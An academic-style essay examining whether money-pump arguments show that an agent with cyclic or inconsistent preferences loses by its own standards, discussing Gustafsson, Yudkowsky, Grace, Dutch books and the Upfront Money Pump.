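# Can an agent with inconsistent preferences do worse by its own lights?

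## What does it mean to say that an agent could have done better by its own lights?

Theories of rational choice usually require that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, a government, or perhaps a machine. The requirement doesn't restrict what the agent likes, so someone may like or loathe pineapple on pizza as long as their preferences are consistent. According to the money-pump argument, the best-known defense of this requirement, an agent whose preferences run in a circle will, given the right series of offers, pay for something it could have kept for free.

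Advocates usually go further and describe the payment as a loss by the agent's own lights, meaning a loss on the agent's own view of what matters. In the classic form of the argument, which Thoma (2024) sets out in *Preferences*, agents with disorderly preferences foreseeably end up with prospects that are "unambiguously bad by their own lights". Rational agents do not end up with such prospects, so they do not have disorderly preferences. Critics reply that an agent with inconsistent preferences may have no settled view of what matters, in which case the loss has to be measured by some other standard. Whether that reply works depends a good deal on what "its own lights" refers to.

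### Preferences that run in a circle

By the definition in the essay *Rational choice*, a person prefers tea to coffee if she is disposed to take tea when coffee is the only alternative. Suppose she also prefers both to water. An observer can then represent her preferences with numbers, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. These numbers are a value assignment, meaning that she prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would represent her preferences equally well, because only the order matters.

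Some preferences admit no value assignment. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Such preferences are called cyclic. A value assignment would have to give one lump a higher number than two, two a higher number than three, and three a higher number than one. The number for one lump would then have to be higher than itself, which is impossible.

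### The dean and the three contracts

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a dean has three possible contracts for a professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B because the higher rank matters more to her than $500, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 matters more to her than the difference in rank. Her current offer is A. The dean knows her preferences and charges $20 for each change of contract.

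| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | $60 |

She prefers each new contract to the one she holds, even after paying $20 to swap. But over the whole round, her salary goes up by $1,000 and then down by $500 twice, while her rank drops two steps and then climbs back one step at a time. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less. The dean can then begin again with C, and ten rounds would cost her $600.

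The story works only if the professor is willing to pay something. Gustafsson explicitly requires that an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers X when it comes with some small cost. Otherwise the professor could escape the pump by preferring never to pay for anything. She must also take each offer as it comes. If she foresaw the whole series, she would stop after the first swap, although Gustafsson goes on to build pumps that work on agents who look ahead.

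She ends up with contract A but $60 poorer, an outcome called a souring of A, or A⁻ for short. A souring of an option is just like the option except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. For a drinker who cares about heat, lukewarm coffee is a souring of the same coffee served hot. Gustafsson mainly assumes that it is irrational to knowingly give up something one cares about for what one could have kept for free. On this view, the rarity of such deans is no defence of her preferences. Gustafsson counts a set of preferences as irrational everywhere if it forces the agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, since whether someone is rational should not depend on luck in whom she meets.

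Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) presented the example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, before it was called a "money pump", a term Gustafsson dates to 1965. In their version, which they said was inspired by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, a cynical department head charges a Mr. S. $25 for each switch. The lost money does not seem to have been their main point. They wrote that a rational choice selects an alternative to which the chooser prefers no other, and Mr. S. has no such alternative because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. This criticism applies even before he pays anything. Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show that Mr. S. pays for what he could have kept.

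Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, likewise treats being exploitable as a sign that the preferences are defective, not as the defect itself. Levy also questions whether Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs of contracts determine what he would prefer if all three were on offer.

Davidson and colleagues also thought it best to treat preferences as standing dispositions and particular choices as evidence of them. If Mr. S. changed his mind about A and C halfway through, his choices would form a cycle even though his preferences were never cyclic.

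Preferences can also lack a value assignment without forming a circle. Davidson and colleagues wonder whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and Gustafsson uses the example of an apple and an orange. Someone might neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. If adding a penny to the apple leaves her as undecided as before, she has a preferential gap, because the penny would have decided the matter had she been indifferent. Agents with gaps face a version of the charge too, but the professor with her circle is the simpler case.

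### The charge

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, introduces expected utility, the practice of weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and asks why anyone should describe good decisions, or those of an advanced AI, in these terms. To show how an agent could have done better by its own lights, he describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts two free trades, first from pineapple to onion and then from onion to mushroom. He ends up with the mushroom slice he would have had anyway, and he has one penny less.

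Without telling the diner how to sort out his preferences, Yudkowsky claims that "no matter how it shakes out" there must have been some better way to act, because the diner could at least have kept the slice and the penny. Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank three toppings. In every ranking, the mushroom slice he ends with ranks the same as the one he started with, so the only relevant difference is the lost penny. This assumes that the diner likes having pennies, as Yudkowsky grants in a footnote. He suggests that anyone who objects that somebody else now has the penny should think instead of the time spent moving slices around, which nobody gained.

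The diner has executed what Yudkowsky calls a "dominated strategy", meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. The word also has a narrower sense, closer to Thoma's, in which a dominated option is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Yudkowsky's example of Alice and her fruit fits this narrower sense. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she had made no trades. She is worse off however she weighs apples against oranges, provided that apples are worth something to her.

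*Coherence theorems*, on Arbital, the website for which Yudkowsky wrote the piece, describes the general form of these results: an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some particular way, or else a particular penalty follows. Accounts of the penalty vary. Yudkowsky writes of people "wantonly giving up things you say you want", while one of the statements collected in the essay *There are no coherence theorems* says that a system which does not act like a maximiser of expected utility "throws away resources". These penalties differ because an agent may not want a given resource, and agents want plenty of things that nobody would count as resources.

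### Whose measure?

To say that the professor has done worse by her own lights could mean that she has done worse according to a single preference of hers, her overall ranking of outcomes, or attitudes that lie behind her preferences. On any of these readings, further argument seems necessary to show that she has done worse.

The professor ended up with A⁻, although A was available and she prefers it. She has therefore done worse by what we can call the pairwise standard, which says that an agent has done worse if it prefers some available alternative to what it got. This standard applies even if she can't assign numerical values to her options and her other preferences are inconsistent. But she may fail it too easily. If she had refused every offer and kept A, she would have preferred C. If she had stopped at C, she would have preferred B, and if she had stopped at B, she would have preferred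 A. If she fails the standard whatever she does, even when she pays the dean nothing, it is not obvious that failing it shows that paying the $60 was a mistake.

*Rational choice* raises a version of this worry. An agent may prefer another option to the outcome she got when she compares only those two, yet find that outcome acceptable when she considers all the options. The two-way comparison then probably gives her no reason, by her own lights, to change anything. The essay proposes asking instead what she would have chosen at the outset from all the options.

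Most people probably take "done better" to mean that the agent ended up lower on her own overall ranking of outcomes than she could have. This is straightforward for an agent with a value assignment. A professor who put A first, B second and C third would keep her money, and if she handed it over by mistake, she would end up lower on her ranking. The professor with circular preferences has no such ranking, for the same reason that the coffee drinker has none. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* even raises the possibility that "preferences" may be a misleading word for incoherent attitudes, since together they do not rank outcomes from better to worse.

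Reversing any one of her three preferences removes the cycle and gives a ranking: A, B, C if she gives up preferring C to A; B, C, A if she gives up preferring A to B; C, A, B if she gives up preferring B to C. As long as she likes money, A ranks above A⁻ in all three. This is Yudkowsky's point about the toppings again, and it is true of these rankings. It is harder to say whether it tells us anything about her, since she holds none of them.

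On Thoma's account, people facing a choice that is not straightforward seldom begin with a settled preference between the options. They first consider what speaks for and against each, such as rank and pay, and form a preference between whole contracts only near the end. That preference is a kind of summary of these considerations, and people can get it wrong. On this view, losing the $60 is bad for the professor because she cares about money, and A⁻ leaves her with less of it than A and nothing extra to make up for it. This is true even though her preferences among the contracts form a circle. Thoma thinks an agent would still do worse by her own lights with A⁻ even if she had somehow come to prefer it to A, so long as the missing money was an unambiguous loss.

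Philosophers who look beyond preferences disagree about what these deeper attitudes are. Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* Thoma is discussing, would add judgements that sort whole options into categories such as "poor", "good" and "great". Thoma replies that these judgements are also summaries, just as open to error as preferences, and that the true standard lies in attitudes to particular features of the options. If the deeper attitudes can overrule the professor's preferences, we also need evidence of what they are, and can't simply assume that she wants whatever a sensible person would want.

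An outside standard, by contrast, measures loss by something that does not depend on the agent's attitudes, such as money, resources or, for an animal, reproductive success. By a monetary standard, the professor is clearly worse off, because she is $60 down. But a hermit who handed over $60 and did not care would be $60 down as well. Gustafsson says that money has no special relationship with rationality, and that someone who does not prefer having more of it does nothing irrational in freely losing it. *Rational choice* makes a similar point about outcomes that are objectively worse: Oblomov, the idle hero of Goncharov's novel, would be indifferent to them, and Satan would welcome them. To show that the professor, unlike the hermit, has done worse by her own lights, an advocate of the argument needs some fact about what she cares about, and her circular preferences make that fact hard to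 state.

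## Does the charge of loss assume a value assignment that the agent does not have?

The money-pump argument is supposed to give the professor a reason to have consistent preferences, and so to have a value assignment. Critics suspect that its advocates already assume one. To call her missing $60 a loss by her own lights, an advocate seems to need a measure that puts A⁻ below A. Her circular preferences don't provide one, and a measure from anywhere else would not be her own. Only agents with consistent preferences clearly have a measure of their own, and they don't need the argument.

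The critics are right about at least some of the formal results in this area. Arbital lists the complete class theorem and Dutch book arguments among its coherence theorems, and both start from a given definition of what counts as a loss.

### Losses given in advance

The complete class theorem comes from statistics. Abraham Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) compares decision procedures by their risk from wrong decisions, which depends on the true state of the world. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, gives a simpler case in which a commuter can cycle to work, take public transit, drive or stay at home. The first two columns of numbers below are the losses in the notes. The other three are the average losses for a commuter who thinks the chance of sun is 90%, 50% or 10%.

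| Choice | Rain | Sun | Sun 90% likely | Sun 50% likely | Sun 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Transit | 5 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Drive | 3 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Stay at home | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Driving has a smaller loss than staying at home in both rain and sun, so staying at home is dominated. Statisticians use the word in a slightly different sense from the one above: one option dominates another if its loss is no greater in any state of the world and smaller in at least one. Each of the other three choices has the lowest average loss under some beliefs about the weather, but staying at home never does.

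The theorem generalises this pattern. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can randomise between actions. Then every undominated option minimises expected loss under some assignment of probabilities to the states. Conversely, any option that minimises expected loss under probabilities that are all above zero is undominated.

Because the theorem lets the agent choose by tossing a coin, it needs more than a value assignment to determine which options are dominated. Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, imagines an action worth 2 in each of two possible worlds, a second worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the other, and a third worth 10 in the first and 1 in the other. None of the three dominates another, yet no probabilities make the first action best. Tossing a fair coin between the second and third is worth 5.5 on average in both worlds, so it dominates the first.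 But that average is meaningful only if the numbers show how much better one outcome is than another, and the numbers in a value assignment, as defined earlier, show only the order.

University of Bath's *Statistical Decision Theory*, another set of lecture notes, allows a loss function to be any function that assigns a number from zero upwards to each pair of state and decision. But some commuters have preferences that no such numbers can represent. Suppose that, in the rain, a commuter prefers driving to transit, transit to cycling, and cycling to driving. No column of losses fits these preferences, just as no value assignment fits the coffee drinker's. The theorem doesn't apply to this commuter, so it gives no grounds for criticizing them.

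Demski tries to assume less. He starts from a ranking of options within each possible world and derives numerical values from it using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to that theorem, preferences over gambles can be represented as expected utility if they meet four conditions. He then sketches how to drop two of the conditions. One of them follows from avoiding dominated options, if the coin tosses count as part of the world. Without the other, some of the values may be infinite. His argument does assume less, but it still needs a ranking within each world, and a commuter with circular preferences about rainy days has no such ranking.

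### Two tickets on the rain

Dutch book arguments concern degrees of belief. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60% sure that it won't. A bookmaker offers her one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for each, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology, gives the same example with 51%, so the agent pays $1.02 for a guaranteed $1.

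The general theorem is that whenever an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side, though not necessarily to the agent. If she had sold the two tickets at 60 cents each, she would have been certain to gain 20 cents.

The theorem yields a sum of money, and treating that sum as a loss for the agent requires further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its main entry on Dutch books, describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might stake $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a magazine, but he would not stake $2 on each and risk having to walk home. So we cannot simply add the prices he would pay for each bet alone to find what he would pay for both. Stating the bets in utility instead of dollars assumes that utilities add up, which is also an assumption about how the agent values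 things.

The philosopher David Christensen responded differently, by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally. Losing 20 cents obviously makes such an agent worse off. But the encyclopedia objects that the fault then lies in the combination of the beliefs and these values, and that the same beliefs might do no harm to an agent with different values.

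Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry in *On expected utility, part 4* (2022). He points out that Dutch book arguments use money as a stand-in for utility, but someone who is only beginning to ask whether to think in terms of utility may not have a utility function for money to stand in for. He prefers to ask whether a person would rather win an ice cream if it rains or if a red ball comes out of an urn with a known share of red balls. The answers show how likely she thinks rain is, provided she always likes ice cream equally well, which is a much weaker assumption than that she has a price for everything.

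A Dutch book can show that an agent who values money will lose some of it because of her beliefs. Neither a Dutch book nor the complete class theorem can show that an agent with no measure of value needs one.

A money pump argument assumes less. An agent who pays for each step round a circle, as the professor does, ends where it began but with less money, and we can prove this without ranking the options. The proof does assume that all the payments are in a common currency, and it shows only that the agent has less of that currency. Demski complains that money pumps in effect define preference as willingness to pay. They also assume that the loss from going round can't influence the agent's choices. Someone who moves forever between strawberry, chocolate and vanilla never gets any ice cream, but the pump works only if she doesn't notice this.

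### Paying for improvements

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on goal-directed behaviour, has argued elsewhere that having less money is not obviously bad for an inconsistent agent. Her example is Yudkowsky's diner, who ends up with his original slice and a penny less. Losing a penny for nothing is bad for somebody with consistent values, but the diner paid the penny because he thought the change of topping was worth it, and he welcomed the next two changes as well.

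An advocate can reply that losing the penny is equivalent to losing some pizza that the diner likes. Grace accepts this, but the loss is also equivalent to a series of pizza improvements, as the story has just shown. The diner prefers the slice with the penny to the slice without it when he compares them directly, yet he approves of every step that leads from one to the other. The advocate needs to explain why the diner should change his ways because of the direct comparison and ignore the steps.

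### From ten dollars to eleven

Grace then makes the stronger claim that an agent with even a small inconsistency may implicitly value a great many things equally. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, whatever else it has. It starts with $10, swaps $1 for an apple, and then swaps the apple for $2, which leaves it with $11. It was indifferent to both swaps. It can also get from $11 back to $10 by buying an apple for $2 and selling it for $1.

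Each further round leaves the agent another dollar richer or poorer, so chains of swaps to which the agent is indifferent link every whole-dollar sum to every other. Such chains also link every number of apples to every other. For example, an agent with two apples can sell one for $2, buy two at $1 each, and have three.

Grace pictures the two exchange rates as two sets of parallel lines on a graph of money against apples. An agent with one exchange rate can only move along a single line, and better holdings lie on lines further out. An agent with two rates can switch between lines that cross, so it can reach any point on the graph. Suppose the first swap is buying an apple for $1 and the second is selling one for $2. To change its holdings by *x* dollars and *y* apples, the agent makes the first swap *x* + 2*y* times and the second *x* + *y* times, reversing a swap if its number is negative.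 For example, the agent loses $5 and keeps the same number of apples if it reverses each swap five times.

The inconsistency also affects how the agent values other goods. If the agent thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is worth one apple at one rate and two apples at the other. Anything else with a price in dollars also has two values in apples, and Grace concludes that the agent would be effectively indifferent between everything.

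If that is right, the objection has considerable force. An agent that drifts from $11 to $10 has lost nothing by its own lights, because $11 and $10 are worth the same to it. Anyone who counts the missing dollar as a loss to the agent is using a measure of value that the agent does not have. Grace also observes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to regard themselves as indifferent between everything, which suggests that the derivation relies on an assumption that isn't true of them.

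### Must indifference carry along a chain?

The derivation depends on the principle that an agent indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, is also indifferent between X and Z. People violate this principle fairly easily. If Gustafsson's coffee drinker cared only about taste, they would be indifferent to each extra lump of sugar but would still prefer three lumps to one.

The agent with the apples presumably also breaks the principle that indifference carries along chains. It is indifferent between $1 and an apple, and between the apple and $2, but if it likes money, it prefers $2 to $1. This is its only inconsistency, and it is there before any trading begins. Since the agent doesn't follow the principle, there is no reason to credit it with the further indifferences that the principle would generate. An agent that did follow the principle would be indifferent between $1 and $2 from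 the start. The collapse would be real for that agent, but it is hard to see what it would be inconsistent about.

Grace might answer that the collapse concerns what the agent will do. The agent is willing to make every swap, so swaps it is happy with can take it from any option to any other. This is true, but advocates of the money-pump argument say the same thing and regard it as the agent's problem. The professor willingly took every step from A to A⁻ and still prefers A, so being willing to take each step doesn't make her indifferent between A and A⁻.

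She might also argue that the advocates, who generally think that rational agents follow the principle, should by their own standards count the agent as indifferent between $10 and $11. I don't think this works, at least not without a further step. The advocates treat the principle as a requirement, which the agent fails to meet, and we can't infer what someone's attitudes are from what they would be if that person were rational.

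Without the collapse, the objection is weaker but still applies. The agent doesn't value everything equally, so the missing dollar may matter to it. But its swaps still conflict with its direct comparisons, and nothing so far settles which shows what the dollar is worth to it.

### What follows from a contradiction

Grace likens the collapse to the rule in classical logic that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone believes both that it is raining and that it is not. Since it is raining, either it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese. But it is not raining. So the Moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other conclusion.

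Hardly anyone with contradictory beliefs reasons this way, and some logicians think it would be a mistake to do so. Logics that reject the rule are called paraconsistent. In some of them, a sentence can be both true and false, and the last step of the proof fails. If "it is raining" is both true and false, then "either it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese" is true and "it is not raining" is also true, but "the Moon is made of cheese" can still be false and not true.

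The chain principle plays the same part in Grace's derivation as that last step does in the proof. Giving up either would mean losing a useful way of reasoning. People rule out alternatives all the time, as when someone who left her keys in her coat or her car finds that they aren't in the coat and concludes that they are in the car. They also use chains of indifference to work out what they would accept for things they have never traded. A sensible agent with one known inconsistency would probably keep using chains except where they cause trouble.

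### Keeping the trouble in one place

The derivation also needs both exchange rates to hold for all holdings. Grace suspected that an inconsistency might stay within a limited region, though she had not worked it out, and the apple example can be adapted to show that it might. Swapping $1 for an apple keeps the total number of dollars and apples the same, while selling an apple for $2 raises it by one. Suppose the agent accepts the $2 rate only when the total after the sale is twelve or less. Chains of swaps then link all holdings with totals up to twelve, but none leads to a holding with a total of thirteen. Even if the agent is indifferent between any two holdings linked by a chain, it can consistently prefer $20 to $19, in which case going from $20 to $19 is a loss by its own ranking of those larger holdings.

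The boundary has to be in the right place. If the agent instead refused the $2 rate only when a sale would leave it with more than $12 in cash, the problem would spread beyond that limit. Starting with $12, it could buy two apples for $1 each, sell one for $2 and then the other for $1, and end with $13.

A commenter under Grace's essay proposed a boundary that people may have, between sacred and secular values. Someone might have inconsistent preferences about apples and dollars but refuse any trade between these and her children's safety, so the inconsistency would not affect their safety. The commenter added that trade in one direction would do no harm, because if she would give up money for her children's safety but never the reverse, no series of swaps could lead from safety back to money.

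An inconsistent agent may therefore have a good measure of some of its losses. That measure applies to the professor's $60 only if her inconsistent preferences don't involve money, which is doubtful because she has been trading money for contracts.

### Three steps ago

Another commenter defended the direct comparison with an example in which a prize could be five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary plates. Offered the first two, a person might choose the larger set because she could keep the ugly plates as spares. Between the larger set and the ordinary plates, she might choose the ordinary ones for their better average quality, and for the same reason she would choose the five lovely plates over the ordinary ones. The commenter based the example loosely on one in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and knew of no experiment with exactly these choices.

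The commenter expected her to catch on quickly if someone charged her 25 cents for each swap. She would compare "three steps ago versus now" and see that she had the same five lovely plates and 75 cents less. On this account, her preferences run in a circle because nobody can hold a whole situation in mind at once, and one pair of prizes draws attention to quantity while the others draw attention to quality.

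That gives her some reason to trust the last comparison over the other three. She starts and ends with the same plates and only the money has changed, so it doesn't matter whether she is attending to the plates' number or their quality. This doesn't fully answer Grace's question, because a preference for more money is one preference among several, and the commenter's explanation concerns human minds, whereas Grace wanted an argument that would also hold for alien AI minds. If an agent's circular preferences did not come from shifting attention, it would have less reason to discount the three swaps, and the case against it would rest on its single preference for having the same plates and 75 cents more.

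## Is one preference of the agent's own enough to show a loss?

An advocate of the money-pump argument may need only one of the professor's preferences to show that she has lost something. She ended up with A⁻, which is her original contract with less money, when she could have had A, which she prefers. Her three preferences among the contracts explain how the dean got her to pay, but her preference for A over A⁻ is what makes the payment a loss by her own standard. The advocate doesn't have to know how good A is, how B and C rank, or which of her preferences she ought to give up.

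But in the dean's original scheme, the agent also fails to look ahead, and a defender of her preferences can blame the loss on that. The advocate therefore needs a case in which the agent knows what is coming and pays anyway.

### Seeing every offer in advance

In the simplest version of the scheme, the dean offers her C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B, and only the last swap costs money. If she knows this beforehand, she can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back to the first. At the last offer she would take A⁻, because she prefers it to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A⁻, and refusing it would leave her with C. Since she prefers C to A, she presumably also prefers C to A⁻, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C, so she accepts it and ends up as an assistant professor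 on $6,000 without paying anything.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a scheme that foresight does not stop. The dean makes three offers and repeats any offer the professor refuses. If she reasons backward, she accepts all three and ends up with A⁻. But to reason this way, she has to predict what she would do after a choice that backward induction counts as irrational, and someone who has just chosen irrationally has little reason to expect her next choice to be rational. Gustafsson accepts this objection. Suppose the professor thinks she would blunder later and end up with C if she accepted the first swap. Refusing it would get her B, which she prefers to C, so she refuses and the scheme fails.

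To avoid this problem, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed the Upfront Money Pump. The professor starts with A. The dean first asks her for $20 in return for nothing. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C. Both swaps are free, and he makes no more offers once she pays or accepts a swap. She knows all this from the start. The table lists the offers in the order she thinks about them.

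| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accepts, because she prefers C to A |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, by accepting the third offer | Accepts, because she prefers B to C |
| First: pay $20 and keep A | A⁻ | B, by accepting the second offer | Accepts, because she prefers A⁻ to B |

So she hands over $20 at once, although she could have kept A by refusing three times. She knows that she would otherwise swap A for B, which she likes less than A⁻, so she pays even though the dean hasn't tricked her.

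This time, the conclusion does not depend on what she would do after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. She would then reach the second offer still rational and still trusting herself to be. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would expect to choose rationally at the third and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and she would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her B instead of A⁻. Since she prefers A⁻ to B, refusing the first offer can't be rational.

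The payment can also be much larger. Suppose an agent would always pay one cent more for the option she prefers, however much both options cost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz imagine an exploiter who first asks such an agent for $1,000,000.02 to leave her with A. Each time she refuses, he offers the next option in the cycle for a cent less, first B, then C, then A again, until he offers C for one cent. By the same reasoning as before, she accepts the first of about a hundred million possible offers. The professor could hardly afford a million dollars on her salary, but a rich agent with the same pattern of preferences would pay it.

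Tom Dougherty proposed a scheme in which the agent doesn't need to predict her own choices. She holds one unit each of A, B and C. She can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a small fee, a unit of B for one of A. She prefers to make each swap whether or not she makes the others, and if she makes all three, she ends up with what she started with, less the fee. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if having more of one doesn't change her preferences. It wouldn't work on the professor, who can't hold three ranks at once.

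### From paying to being irrational

Gustafsson needs two principles to infer from the payment that the professor's preferences are at fault. The Principle of Unexploitability applies to an agent who knows which offers are coming and could keep X by refusing them all. Under this principle, she should not follow a plan that leaves her with a souring of X if she prefers X to that souring. This preference is the principle's only measure of loss, so the hermit who does not care about his $60 never violates the principle.

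Under the second principle, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. The professor's preferences would force her to pay the dean in the Upfront Money Pump, and paying breaks the first principle. Her preferences are therefore irrational even if she never meets such a dean.

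Some critics object that an agent with cyclic preferences might lose only a trivial sum. Gustafsson agrees with Frederic Schick that any payment is enough, because being exploitable signals irrationality, however little she pays.

It is less clear whether A was really available to her. At the first offer, she can't make her later self turn down B and C, so A⁻ may be the best she can get. Gustafsson grants that paying the $20 seems rational given her preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't count on herself to keep A.

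Brian Hedden has argued that such losses need not be anyone's fault. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose sensibly and end up with an outcome both like less than one they could have reached together, and we don't usually conclude that either of them is irrational. Perhaps the professor today and the professor in ten minutes are like those two people. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the two players having different preferences, whereas the professor's preferences stay the same throughout. This seems right. She loses money because of how her preferences fit together, not because she changes her mind. But it doesn't follow that the preferences are irrational, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explicitly leave open whether being exploitable shows that they are.

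### A payment small enough

The pump works only if some A⁻ is worse than A but still better than B. Gustafsson assumes that one always exists, on the grounds that anyone who prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin. A commenter on the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists this as one of several assumptions that a money-pump argument needs.

An agent may prefer A to B by less than any payment she could make. Suppose she cares about money only in whole cents, and would rather have B than have A and lose a cent. Then, at least if she has to pay in money, there is no A⁻ that she ranks between A and B, so she would refuse to pay at the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump.

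In a footnote, Gustafsson suggests replacing the payment with a chance of having to pay. The agent who won't give up a cent for A might still accept a one-in-ten chance of losing a cent. An exploiter would then get her money only some of the time, but he would risk nothing by trying.

Even this won't work on everyone. One lump of sugar tastes the same as two to the coffee drinker, who prefers one only because it is less sugar. That preference may be just a tie-breaker, which the drinker would ignore to avoid any chance of losing a cent.

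But an exploiter can start the Upfront Money Pump anywhere in the circle. Suppose the drinker has a cup with three lumps, and a café owner asks for a cent to leave it alone. If the drinker refuses, the owner offers to swap it for a cup with one lump, and if the drinker refuses again, for a cup with two. The drinker would accept the last offer, because three lumps and two taste the same. Foreseeing this, the drinker would accept one lump at the second offer rather than end up with two. So at the first offer, the drinker can either pay a cent to keep three lumps or refuse and end up with one. The drinker can taste that difference, and will pay if the extra sweetness is worth a cent.

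So the exploiter needs only one of the three preferences to be strong enough to justify a payment or the risk of one. If none is, the exploiter could still impose a loss other than money, such as a minute's wait or a slightly cooler cup, on an agent who cares about such things. Some agents may escape all of this, and if so, the argument does not show that their preferences are irrational. But the objection doesn't help the professor, who gives up $500 a year for one step in rank and would hardly let $20 stop her.

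### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Chrisoula Andreou objects that it begs the question to argue that ending up with A⁻ is bad because the professor prefers something else she could have had. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers some other option to each one. Suppose it is irrational to end up with an option when she prefers another available one. Then she can't choose rationally from A, B and C at all. It follows that her preferences are irrational, unless a rational person can face a choice in which every option is irrational. This argument doesn't need the dean or his $20, and anyone who thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational will reject the supposition it starts from.

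In *The Irrelevance of the Diachronic Money-Pump Argument for Acyclicity* (2013), Gustafsson had already argued that the dean was unnecessary. As Levy recounts, Gustafsson replaced the series of swaps with a single choice among all three contracts. Whichever one Mr. S. chooses, he prefers another. Planning ahead or stopping after a few swaps doesn't help him, because there are no swaps. He violates what Gustafsson called the non-dominated choice principle, which forbids choosing an option if one prefers another that is available. ("Dominated" here means only that the agent prefers something else.) Andreou would say that this principle is what is in dispute.

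Levy doubts that Mr. S. has to be dissatisfied with his choice. Gustafsson had argued that we don't need to know which contract Mr. S. would take, only that he would take one. Levy replies that this settles what Mr. S. ends up with but not what he prefers, because we know only his preferences between pairs of options. Levy uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying would make him feel like a coward. If he can choose any of the three, he may happily go to Rome, since that would seem cultured and not cowardly.

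Levy thinks that someone who prefers C to A when nothing else is on offer may have no such preference when B is also available. She could then choose A from the three without regret, or pick one at random. One could also reply that Maurice's preferences aren't really circular, because staying at home to avoid the mountains is a different option from simply staying at home, but Levy thinks the point holds even if we don't redescribe the options in this way.

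Levy is right that preferences between pairs do not settle what a person prefers among three options. Still, it would be odd if adding contract B changed the professor's preference between A and C. She cares about rank and pay, and B doesn't change the rank or pay in either of them. If she stops minding that A pays $1,000 less than C, we would want to know why. Levy's criticism shows that the argument from a single choice does not cover every cycle, but it gives the professor no particular reason to be content with A.

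Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, denies that a single choice can involve a cycle. The argument assumes the theory of revealed preference, that people's choices reveal what they prefer, although Piper has argued against that theory elsewhere. On this theory, if Mr. S. chooses only once, he most prefers whatever he takes, and he can have circular preferences only if he has made several choices over time. Piper allows that Gustafsson could reject the theory, but thinks he would then need another account of preference. Gustafsson has since proposed that to prefer one option to another is to be disposed to rank it higher in one's mind when comparing them. If he is right, Mr. S. can have circular preferences before he has chosen anything.

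Neither of these criticisms has much force against the comparison between A and A⁻, which is contract A with $20 less. It is hard to see how the presence of B or C could stop the professor from minding the loss of $20, in the way that the offer of a trip to Rome might stop Maurice from minding that he isn't on a mountain. Each of the three contracts also has an advantage over each of the others, in either rank or pay, while A⁻ has no advantage over A.

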